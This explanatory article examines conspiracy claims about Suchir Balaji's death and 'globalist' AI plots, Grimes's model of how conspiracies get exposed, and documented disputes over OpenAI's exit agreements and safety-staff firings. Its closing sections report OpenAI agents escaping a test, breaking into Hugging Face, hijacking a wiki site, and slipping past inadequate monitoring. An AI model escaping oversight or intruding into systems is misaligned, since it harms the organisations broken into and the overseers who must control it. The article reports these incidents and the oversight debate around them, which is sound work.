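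When Altman began to say that he had rarely been accused of such a thing in an interview, Carlson cut in: "I'm not accusing you at all. I'm just saying his mother says that." Altman said that it sounded like an accusation. "Of course," Carlson replied, and denied making one. He denied it a third time a little later. Taken literally, the denials are consistent with his other statements, because a person can be sure that someone was murdered without knowing who was responsible. But Carlson had told his audience that Balaji was murdered after accusing Altman's company, and Altman was the only suspect he had mentioned. The Daily Beast reported in its headline that Carlson had asked Altman whether he ordered a murder. That was not quite accurate, but it shows how listeners could interpret the exchange.

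Altman conceded more than Carlson did. He said the death had "sounded very suspicious" when he first heard about it, and that after the first information came out he had thought it didn't look like a suicide. Carlson took this as support, saying "I'm not being crazy here." But Altman said a second, more detailed report had changed his mind, and asked Carlson why it had not changed his. Carlson said the report made no sense to him and went back to the wires, the blood and the takeaway order, without saying what finding would have persuaded him.

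Altman is an interested party, so his belief in the official finding adds nothing to the evidence for it. He was right, however, that many people who die by suicide leave no note, and he said that some order food beforehand. He said he had offered to speak to Ramarao and that she had declined. He added that in the family's position he would also want answers and would probably not be satisfied with any. He complained that the tone of the conversation lacked respect for Balaji's memory and family. Carlson replied that he was asking "at the behest of" Balaji's family.

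Carlson also misdescribed what the authorities had done. He said that San Francisco had "refused to investigate it beyond just calling it a suicide", but Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* pointed out that the police had investigated. Carlson also said that he had contacted Khanna "and nothing ever happened". Khanna had publicly called for an investigation within about a day of the January episode, and the city had released the examiner's report a month later. Carlson was entitled to find the report unconvincing, but listeners who had not followed the case would have thought that officials had done nothing.

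### Musk's reply and the story in 2026

Hours after the interview, Musk replied on X to a post about it by Jason Calacanis, an investor and podcaster, writing, "He was murdered." In December, when almost no official information was available, Musk had said only that the death did not seem like a suicide. By September the authorities had published their case for suicide, including the locked door and the entry records, yet Musk stated as fact that it was murder, without giving any new evidence.

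Conservative print media also took up the story. In the Spectator article *My son was murdered after whistleblowing on OpenAI*, Mac Ghlionn put "suicide" in quotation marks when reporting Altman's view and presented Balaji's mother as agreeing with Carlson.

Coverage also continued after The Standard published its investigation of the family's claims in January 2026. In April the podcast Mile Higher released a 90-minute episode, *His Parents Demand Answers... Did OpenAI Cover-Up Suchir Balaji's Death?* (2026). In May ABC7 News reported that the parents' immediate goal was to have the official manner of death changed from suicide to undetermined, although they still hoped to prove a homicide. They also planned to meet policymakers in Washington about protection for whistleblowers and court witnesses, and later about AI governance. Lawmakers can support such protection without taking a view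 on how Balaji died.

### What helped it spread

The authorities took 80 days to publish their evidence. Ramarao's post, Musk's first reply, Carlson's first episode, Khanna's appeal and the memecoin all came within that period. Subramaniam Vincent, a media ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told the Mercury News that the police's near silence after a quick finding gave sympathetic people cause for concern. An earlier report would probably have left less room for speculation, but it might not have stopped Carlson or Musk, because both made their firmest claims months after the report was published.

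Ramarao was also an unusually persuasive source. She had lost her only child, had seen the apartment and was willing to talk to almost anyone. An interviewer who questions a bereaved mother closely can look cruel, and so can a company that contradicts her. She knew her son well, which made her a good witness to his character and plans but gave her no special knowledge of forensic evidence. Audiences could easily confuse the two kinds of testimony because both came from her.

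Musk had his own reasons to repeat the claim. He ran a competitor to OpenAI and had sued the company in March 2024, dropped the case in June and revived it in August. In August 2025, two of his companies sued OpenAI and Apple. None of this shows that he was insincere or wrong, but his posts spread the story without adding evidence, and readers who took them as independent confirmation were mistaken. Nolan Higdon, who studies propaganda at California State University, East Bay, mentioned a more ordinary incentive to the Mercury News: murder attracts attention, which helps podcasters sell advertising and can earn influencers money from their posts.

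Musk and Carlson had drawn quick conclusions from an earlier death in San Francisco. In 2023 they used the killing of Bob Lee, a technology founder, to portray the city as overrun by violent crime. A jury later convicted a technology consultant who knew Lee.

Higdon called the Balaji story a "baseless conspiracy" that attracted people from across the political spectrum. Many conservatives distrust official findings, he said, but people of all political views complain that the rich and powerful escape accountability. A Democratic congressman, Indian television and a true-crime podcast helped spread the story, so describing it as an invention of the populist right would be wrong. Carlson brought it to a large audience on the populist right and, in September, named a suspect.

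Many people had also heard a similar story earlier that year. John Barnett, a former Boeing quality manager who had raised safety concerns about the company's aircraft, died in March 2024 while giving evidence in his legal case against it. Police concluded that he had died by suicide, but people online had already begun to accuse Boeing of killing him. Garfinkle and Schwartz compared the speculation about the two deaths. In both cases, a former employee had publicly accused a powerful company and then died while a court case was under way. Someone who remembered Barnett's death as a murder would readily see Balaji's as another. But because Barnett's death was found to be a suicide, the comparison does not support a claim of murder. Barnett's family later sued Boeing without disputing that he had taken his own life. They argued that the company's treatment of him had caused the distress that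 led to his death, a claim that lawyers could test against personnel files, emails and medical records.

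## What do the globalist-plot stories claim, and where do they break down?

Globalist-plot stories claim that AI companies, drug makers, governments or international bodies are secretly working together and using AI as one of their tools. These stories cover whole industries and many years, whereas the claim that somebody killed Suchir Balaji concerns one apartment over a few days and can be checked against police records. Most globalist-plot stories start from something real, often an executive's public remark, and most fail when the narrator infers a hidden purpose from it.

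### Where the frame comes from

"Globalist" can be an ordinary political word. The Israeli philosopher Yoram Hazony told UnHerd that "globalism" is useful shorthand for "liberal internationalism", and someone who attacks trade agreements or treaties in those terms is not alleging a plot. But Bunk's *The Origins of the 'Globalist' Slur* dates the antisemitic use of "globalist" to the 1940s. Critics say the word echoes the old charge that Jews are loyal to a worldwide conspiracy instead of their own countries. They objected in 2018, when Donald Trump said of his departing economic adviser Gary Cohn, who is Jewish, "He may be a globalist, but I still like him." Jewish groups in Britain made the same complaint in 2022 after the politician Nigel Farage used the label for Grant Shapps, the new home secretary.

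An older name for the supposed plan is the "New World Order". A glossary in the National Library of Scotland's *History of Antisemitism* summarises the myth as the belief that Jewish members of a secret society, the Illuminati, are the "hidden hand" behind every modern war and revolution. A 2022 New Statesman essay follows the idea into American politics, where by 1991 the televangelist Pat Robertson was using "globalist agenda" more or less interchangeably with the title of his bestseller, *The New World Order*. Most promoters of these theories cite earlier promoters as evidence, so even many books with many footnotes provide very little support. Robertson, for example, was criticised for quoting one earlier promoter, Nesta Webster, uncritically.

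Many people who say "globalist" don't know this history and aren't referring to Jews. Even a White House memo uses the word, to describe Dario Amodei's approach to AI. Still, a story about a hidden elite steering world events against the nations has the same plot as the older antisemitic one.

Before AI, the usual villain was the World Economic Forum, which brings politicians and executives together each year in Davos, Switzerland. In June 2020 the Forum launched the "Great Reset", a set of proposals for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. People online claimed it was a secret plan for world government, and that elites had invented or exploited COVID-19 to carry it out. They often quoted a line from a 2016 Forum video, "You'll own nothing, and you'll be happy". The line came from a Danish politician's sketch of life in 2030, which the Forum itself had published. It is fair to object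 that the Forum gives rich people access to governments, but the Forum has no power to make laws.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) recorded related claims from the same period, including that the virus was a means of suppressing freedom around the world and that Bill Gates was using it to microchip people through vaccines. By January 2025, then, many people had already heard claims linking technology billionaires, vaccines and global control.

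### Stargate and the cancer vaccine

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced the Stargate project at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank joined him. The companies would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure. According to a Rolling Stone article by Miles Klee, summarised in AlterNet's *Trump's support of $500B AI project enrages MAGA conspiracy theorists*, the companies planned to build data centres while the administration cleared regulatory obstacles.

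Ellison gave cancer treatment as an example of what AI might do. He said that once doctors had sequenced the genes of a patient's tumour, they could design an mRNA vaccine against that tumour and have robots make it "in about 48 hours". Several COVID-19 vaccines also use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein.

Six days later the physician Simone Gold told her newsletter readers that Stargate was "an AI-powered, personalized mRNA cancer vaccine". Her article, *Say NO to the AI-Powered Biotech Takeover of Medicine* (Gold, 2025), describes an "unholy alliance" between technology and drug companies. An account on X wrote that "they" had already used mRNA vaccines to "literally disarm immune systems". Others went further and told a story of depopulation. *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy*, an alert for public health workers from the Public Health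 Communications Collaborative, reported posts predicting a "mass extinction event" and posts claiming that companies had designed the cancer vaccines to treat cancers caused by the COVID-19 vaccines.

These stories all begin with a remark Ellison made on camera. Gold's version presents one possible use of a data centre as the project's purpose. The depopulation version adds that Ellison and everyone else involved intend to kill people, a claim for which nobody has offered any evidence. Such a plot would also be hard to carry out, because an mRNA therapy goes through the same safety screening and approval as any other drug. The plotters would have to deceive or recruit the regulators, and even then doctors and families would notice the deaths.

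The treatment also predates the data-centre project. A British patient received an mRNA cancer therapy in October 2023, as PolitiFact noted when it checked a February 2024 rumour that King Charles's cancer diagnosis was a ruse to promote the therapy. Believers had therefore voiced much the same suspicion about the king a year before they voiced it about the data centres.

Several critics on the right did not allege a plot. In Blaze Media's *Trump's new mRNA vaccine*, Ron Simmons, a guest on his daughter Allie Beth Stuckey's programme, said the idea of a 48-hour vaccine "scares me to death". He also made broad claims about harm from the COVID-19 vaccines without giving evidence, but ended by saying he was excited about Stargate. Simmons seems to have taken 48 hours to mean the time needed to develop a new vaccine, whereas Ellison was talking about producing one for a single patient. It is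 sensible to ask how regulators would test a product that is different for everybody, and Ellison did not address this in his remark.

Robert Malone, an early mRNA researcher who opposed widespread use of the COVID-19 vaccines, dismissed the idea as "hype", according to Zeale. He told Alex Jones that it sounded like a pitch to wealthy investors for something that was "really smoke and mirrors", Mugglehead reported. His explanation conflicts with the depopulation story, because Ellison was not preparing a working weapon if he was selling a product that may never work. Jones's audience heard this explanation from a guest with strong credentials among vaccine sceptics.

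### Job losses, basic income and a six-week delay

Another story is that warnings about AI and jobs are a pretext for universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. Wynton Hall, who works for Breitbart, presented them as one on Steve Bannon's *War Room* in March 2026. AI company leaders have discussed the connection between AI and basic income openly. Altman helped fund an American trial that gave a thousand people $1,000 a month for three years. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people.

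Hall gives no evidence that the warnings are insincere. Someone who honestly expects AI to destroy jobs has an obvious reason to support payments to people who lose them. To show that the warnings are a pretext, Hall would need something like an internal message in which executives admit that they do not believe their own forecasts. There is a good argument against basic income even if the warnings are sincere. People who live on a payment depend on whoever controls it, and they may lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to withhold their work.

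The pseudonymous blogger Sundance made a broader accusation on the populist site The Conservative Treehouse on 30 November 2026. According to *Anthropic Outlines the AI Legislation Needed for Government Capture* (Sundance, 2026), the Washington establishment loves Amodei because he would let government "capture, tax and apportion" the benefits of AI according to each person's "DEI merit" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Sundance links to Amodei's essay proposing new legislation but quotes nothing from it about distributing benefits this way.

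The post also claims that Amodei told all of Anthropic's developers to stop work until socialists take office in January. But the company's statement, which Sundance then quotes, is much narrower. Anthropic was postponing the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, and a company can postpone it while its developers do other work.

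The dates coincide with the arrival of a new Congress, but one arrives every second January, and Sundance has no document or witness connecting the two events. Some of the post's own material counts against the theory, because it shows Amodei urging the outgoing Congress to add three of its existing bills on computer chips to the annual defence act. A message about the election from somebody who helped choose the dates would be evidence for Sundance's theory.

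Much of the post is ordinary, if rude, political criticism. Sundance argues that the proposed rules would protect Anthropic from competitors and tells readers to keep the company's interests in mind when studying the essay, which is good advice for reading any company's proposals about its own industry. Whether a particular rule would favour Anthropic depends on its text, and Amodei could sincerely believe in a law that also made his company richer.

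### Complaints about power

Criticism of AI companies' power often sounds like a conspiracy narrative without being one. In September 2026, Tucker Carlson interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. RT en Español's *¿Cuán poderosa es la oligarquía tecnológica de la IA?* (2026) reported part of the conversation. Carlson suggested that AI companies were more powerful than the government. Soares agreed "in a sense" and said the companies' power grows when people do not understand what the companies are doing.

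Soares's example was the ability to break into almost any computer without the owner clicking on or downloading anything. He estimated that only Israel's Mossad and the US National Security Agency could do this in January 2026, and that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could as well by March. He said he lacked the security clearance to know the exact figures. The Russian state-funded outlet RT ran a looser version under its headline, applying the comparison to "these companies" in general.

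Neither man alleged a secret plan. Their discussion starts from the fact that AI models have become very good at hacking. Carlson's inference from this is weak, because a company that can break into computers still has to obey courts and tax inspectors. Soares made an argument that AI safety advocates make everywhere, and he did not turn it into a story about globalists for Carlson's audience.

Bannon's talk of "techno-feudalism" is mostly a prediction that a few owners of technology are becoming lords and everybody else their serfs. People can dispute that with figures on wages, ownership and market share. Only a claim that the owners had secretly agreed to bring it about would need evidence of a plot.

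### The "free will" headline

On 25 November 2026, the mainstream outlet Axios published a story with nearly all the elements of a globalist-plot narrative. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She described "a consensus" among "some employees", which leaves it unclear how many people hold the view.

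The article also mentions a slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in ...". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) dates the slide to 2023. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that humans will hand over control the "silent consensus". He told Axios that the expectation was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them think it is good.

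The headline used stronger wording than the reporting. The sources described giving up *some* decisions to systems that do not yet exist. Critics told Mills that this would put humanity on a slippery slope towards losing free will, and the headline presents the dispute as one over surrendering free will. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate still has her free will. If she could never dismiss the surgeon, she would have a real complaint, but it would be about power and consent.

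Amodei replied on X the same day. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. In the post, quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* (Nash, 2026), he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always called it faster and more decisive than democracy. He says he would reject both even if the claim about speed were true.

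He distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) thought the industry was finding it increasingly hard to keep the two questions apart. Amodei himself has mixed views on automation. He said slowing or stopping some uses of AI might make sense, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).

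The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that the post did not address his earlier remarks. Most of the remarks Mills collected fit his distinction fairly well. In February he said people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which sounds like driving or medicine. He has said AI systems might one day direct research and give orders to humans, as a professor does in a laboratory. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

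The passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the denial. An AI system that distributes an economy's resources according to what it thinks "makes sense to reward in humans" would come close to governing. Amodei offered this as one possibility and added that the system's judgements could derive from human values, so the passage doesn't show that he wants such a system. But he overstated his case when he wrote that no careful reader could have reached a different conclusion about his views.

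Someone could easily turn these facts into a story in which Anthropic secretly intends to put a machine in charge of mankind and its chief denied it when a reporter found out. The slide is the best evidence for this story because the company did not choose to publish it. But a phrase on one slide does not show what the company decided to build. A company spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight, and outsiders can test whether the model does so. Internal instructions to train Claude to undermine oversight would be strong evidence of a plot, but nobody has produced any.

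Most of the rest was already public. Amodei made his remarks in interviews and essays, where Mills found them. Zhou dislikes the idea of a handover and was answering people who support it, including the writer Scott Alexander. They defend the idea under their own names, so anyone who opposes it can argue with them directly.

The loudest objections came from the industry and from a Democrat. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both men work for competitors of Anthropic, which had gone public the week before. Amodei accused his rivals of adopting slogans without changing their products. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, sounded like Bannon when he said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots,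 not to agents".

Populist outlets seem to have given the story little attention in its first days. Five days after the Axios report, Sundance published a long attack on Amodei that did not mention free will, the employees or the slide. Sundance complained that Amodei wants government to control AI, which is close to the opposite of wanting AI to control government.

### How many people would have to know?

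Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a large plot could stay secret. His model assumes that every plotter has the same small chance of exposing the plot in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. If *p* is that chance and *N* the number of plotters, the chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this second figure as a steady yearly rate of failure. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

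1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

With *p* at 0.000004, or four in a million, the formula gives these results:

| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure in 5 years | Chance of exposure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 81% | over 99.9% |

In Grimes's model, larger plots are much more likely to be exposed, but mid-sized ones are more likely to stay secret than the model's reputation suggests. By his figures, a thousand people have a better than four-in-five chance of keeping a secret for half a century. He wrote that conspiracies of a thousand or more people "quickly become untenable" because he used a strict standard, counting a plot as untenable once its chance of exposure passed 5 per cent.

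Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, then calculated *p* from how long it had lasted and how many people were involved. PRISM (30,000 people over six years) and Tuskegee (6,700 over 25) both gave about four in a million. The FBI case (500 people over six years) gave a figure some 60 times higher.

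He used the lowest figure to favour the plotters. With the FBI's figure, a plot involving a thousand people would have about a 66 per cent chance of exposure within five years, instead of 2 per cent.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that some of the paper's curves for the chance of exposure fell over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes had modelled plots whose members die off, but had put the changing number of plotters into a formula for a constant rate. His *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk year by year. The correction does not change the formula above, which is for a constant number of plotters, the case on which the paper's main conclusions relied.

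The formula also uses the chance of at least one leak in a period as if it were a rate, so the answer depends on the length of the period. In his 2021 paper on COVID-19, Grimes counted in weeks and found that a plot by 14 drug companies with about 887,000 employees would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 45 weeks. Counting in years, with the same number of people and the same leak rate, gives about 160 weeks. The difference is negligible for small plots, and for 100,000 people over five years it changes the chance of exposure only from 81 to about 86 per cent.

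Critics have mostly questioned the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of people are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes counted the agency's whole workforce, "from director down to janitor", when perhaps only hundreds or tens knew. Grimes had acknowledged this and chose high counts deliberately because they make plotters look more discreet. Robbins accepted that a secret is very unlikely to stay hidden when many people know it, but thought everybody knew that already.

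Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more damaging criticisms. All three scandals came to light, and nobody can count the plots that never did, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The cases also differ widely. Researchers published articles about the Tuskegee study in medical journals during the study, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. People have confessed to parts in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King without changing the accepted accounts, partly because false confessions are common and hard to tell from true ones.

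The number of plotters is equally uncertain. For a faked moon landing, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as plotters, and calculated a 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years. Hagen suggests that a few hundred might have been enough. With 400 people, the formula gives less than a one-in-twelve chance of exposure in 50 years. A better argument against the hoax, which Hagen mentions, is that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight and their government would have been eager to expose a fake.

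The model therefore counts against a story only if the plot would require a great many people to know about it. A vaccine that kills much of the population probably would, since drug companies, regulators and researchers in many countries would all have to see the results and keep quiet. But the formula gives a private agreement among ten executives a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure over 50 years. Defenders of a globalist plot can always answer Grimes by claiming that fewer people know about it.

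A plot known to only ten people would need hundreds of thousands of others to carry it out without being told what it is, and it would have to stay on course through every election, lawsuit and engineering failure. Hagen cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to theories in which conspirators control everything because "nothing ever comes off exactly as intended". The supposed plotters would also have to cooperate, and the heads of the AI companies do not behave as if they do. Musk has sued OpenAI and criticised Stargate. Altman and Wang publicly rejected the views that people attribute to Amodei, and Amodei accused his rivals of posturing. They could be staging all of it, but then both their quarrels and their agreements would count as evidence for the plot.

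## Which complaints inside these stories are documented?

Police and the medical examiner found that Suchir Balaji died by suicide, and no published evidence connects OpenAI to his death. But OpenAI staff have complained since at least 2024 about how the company treats its critics, and readers can check much of what they say against contracts, letters and the company's public statements.

### The exit agreements

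Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign although he expected it to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares. The company then said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. This complaint is among the best documented about any AI company because OpenAI conceded it. Its defence that it never took back shares is weak, since the threat alone can keep people quiet.

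In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reproduced it in full. The signatories asked companies to stop using nondisparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to take such concerns to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

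OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal, so neither met the request for an outside channel. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for changing its agreements but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported in July that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's past nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC rewards for useful tips. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI said its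 policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. These are allegations, but the SEC could check them by reading the agreements.

Members of Congress from both parties took up the staff's concerns that summer. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) described a letter from Republican senator Chuck Grassley citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May release date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. Five senators led by Democrat Brian Schatz also asked how OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

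Another letter to Altman, from Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, contains a good example of why insiders matter. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and confirmed it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the worst of that summer's accidents. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the break-in,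 and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, and each gave a separate account on X. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He received nothing in writing.

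Balesni gave a similar account, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied ever doing. In the joint letter, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also denied telling the technology publication The Information about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

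OpenAI gave Wang a different explanation, telling her she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting work, that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that IT had not done so. Her request to IT and the mail server's logs should settle that part of the dispute.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly"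 agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not publicly specified any violation, but Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained.

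Both sides agree that OpenAI fired three safety staff and that contact with outside safety researchers was part of the dispute for at least two of them. They disagree about the motive. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but that is his inference, and two of the three had been doing work that the company had commissioned or approved. Because OpenAI hasn't given details, nobody outside the company can check its reasons, and colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may decide that it is safest not to talk to outside researchers. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals, so OpenAI's silence doesn't prove that its reasons were pretexts.

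A similar dispute followed OpenAI's earlier firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. The official reason was that he had shared a planning memo with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had removed confidential material from that memo, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of another memo, about the company's security. The blog post *OpenAI #8* discusses his account at length. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

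On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the 2026 firings. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three who were fired had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

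The lawmakers' more serious complaint was that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar's group took this from the New York Times and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the report is right, OpenAI had adequate warning but prioritized speed. The employees' messages and the executives' replies would show whether the report is accurate.

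By then OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place. On the day of their letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the July incident with its new monitors and that they had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.

### What whistleblower law covers

The three researchers would probably get little help from the law. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy institute LawAI, on the reasons. California protects employees who disclose wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude from this that OpenAI was right to fire the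 researchers, and said he would wait for the facts.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law written for the most advanced AI developers. It forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the nonprofit later accused OpenAI of intimidation.

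SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A worker elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, METR or Redwood Research. It does not cover copyright either, so it would not have applied to Balaji's complaint even if it had been in force when he made it.

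Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties, and the bill went to committee. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of law to regulators, to Congress or within their company. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court for reinstatement and back pay, and those rights could not be waived in an employment contract. That last provision addresses the complaint about the exit agreements. But the bill would not give people a general right to take company documents to outside researchers.

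There is a reasonable case for that gap. Details of a model's security could help thieves or rivals, and a company will hesitate to invite auditors in if any employee may decide what they should see. The signatories of the 2024 letter would answer that groups such as METR have the expertise to understand a warning about a frontier model, which regulators often lack. A law could meet both concerns by protecting disclosures to a short list of approved auditors who are bound to secrecy. Korbak's case also raises the narrower question of whether he went beyond what OpenAI had authorised when it asked him to talk to METR. A written agreement on the scope of the audit would have made that much easier to decide.

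### What companies can keep secret about accidents

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar noted that METR itself had left open whether the incident was "part of a broader pattern". He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

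Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August for more information about recent security lapses, and both companies provided some of it. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency* (2026), published by Casar's office, includes his complaint that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs" of what the agents did. OpenAI did tell Congress that it was building automated shutdown procedures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

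OpenAI could decline because a letter from individual members of Congress is only a request. Other bodies have more power. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to the company around the start of October, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Casar's first letter went out, The Next Web noted that the companies had disclosed every known incident themselves and that no regulator had caught one. The first claim soon needed correcting, because OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan reported that the company apparently knew for months and said nothing until independent researchers revealed the hijacking. By the start of October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity" and conceded that it needed clearer standards for deciding when to disclose.

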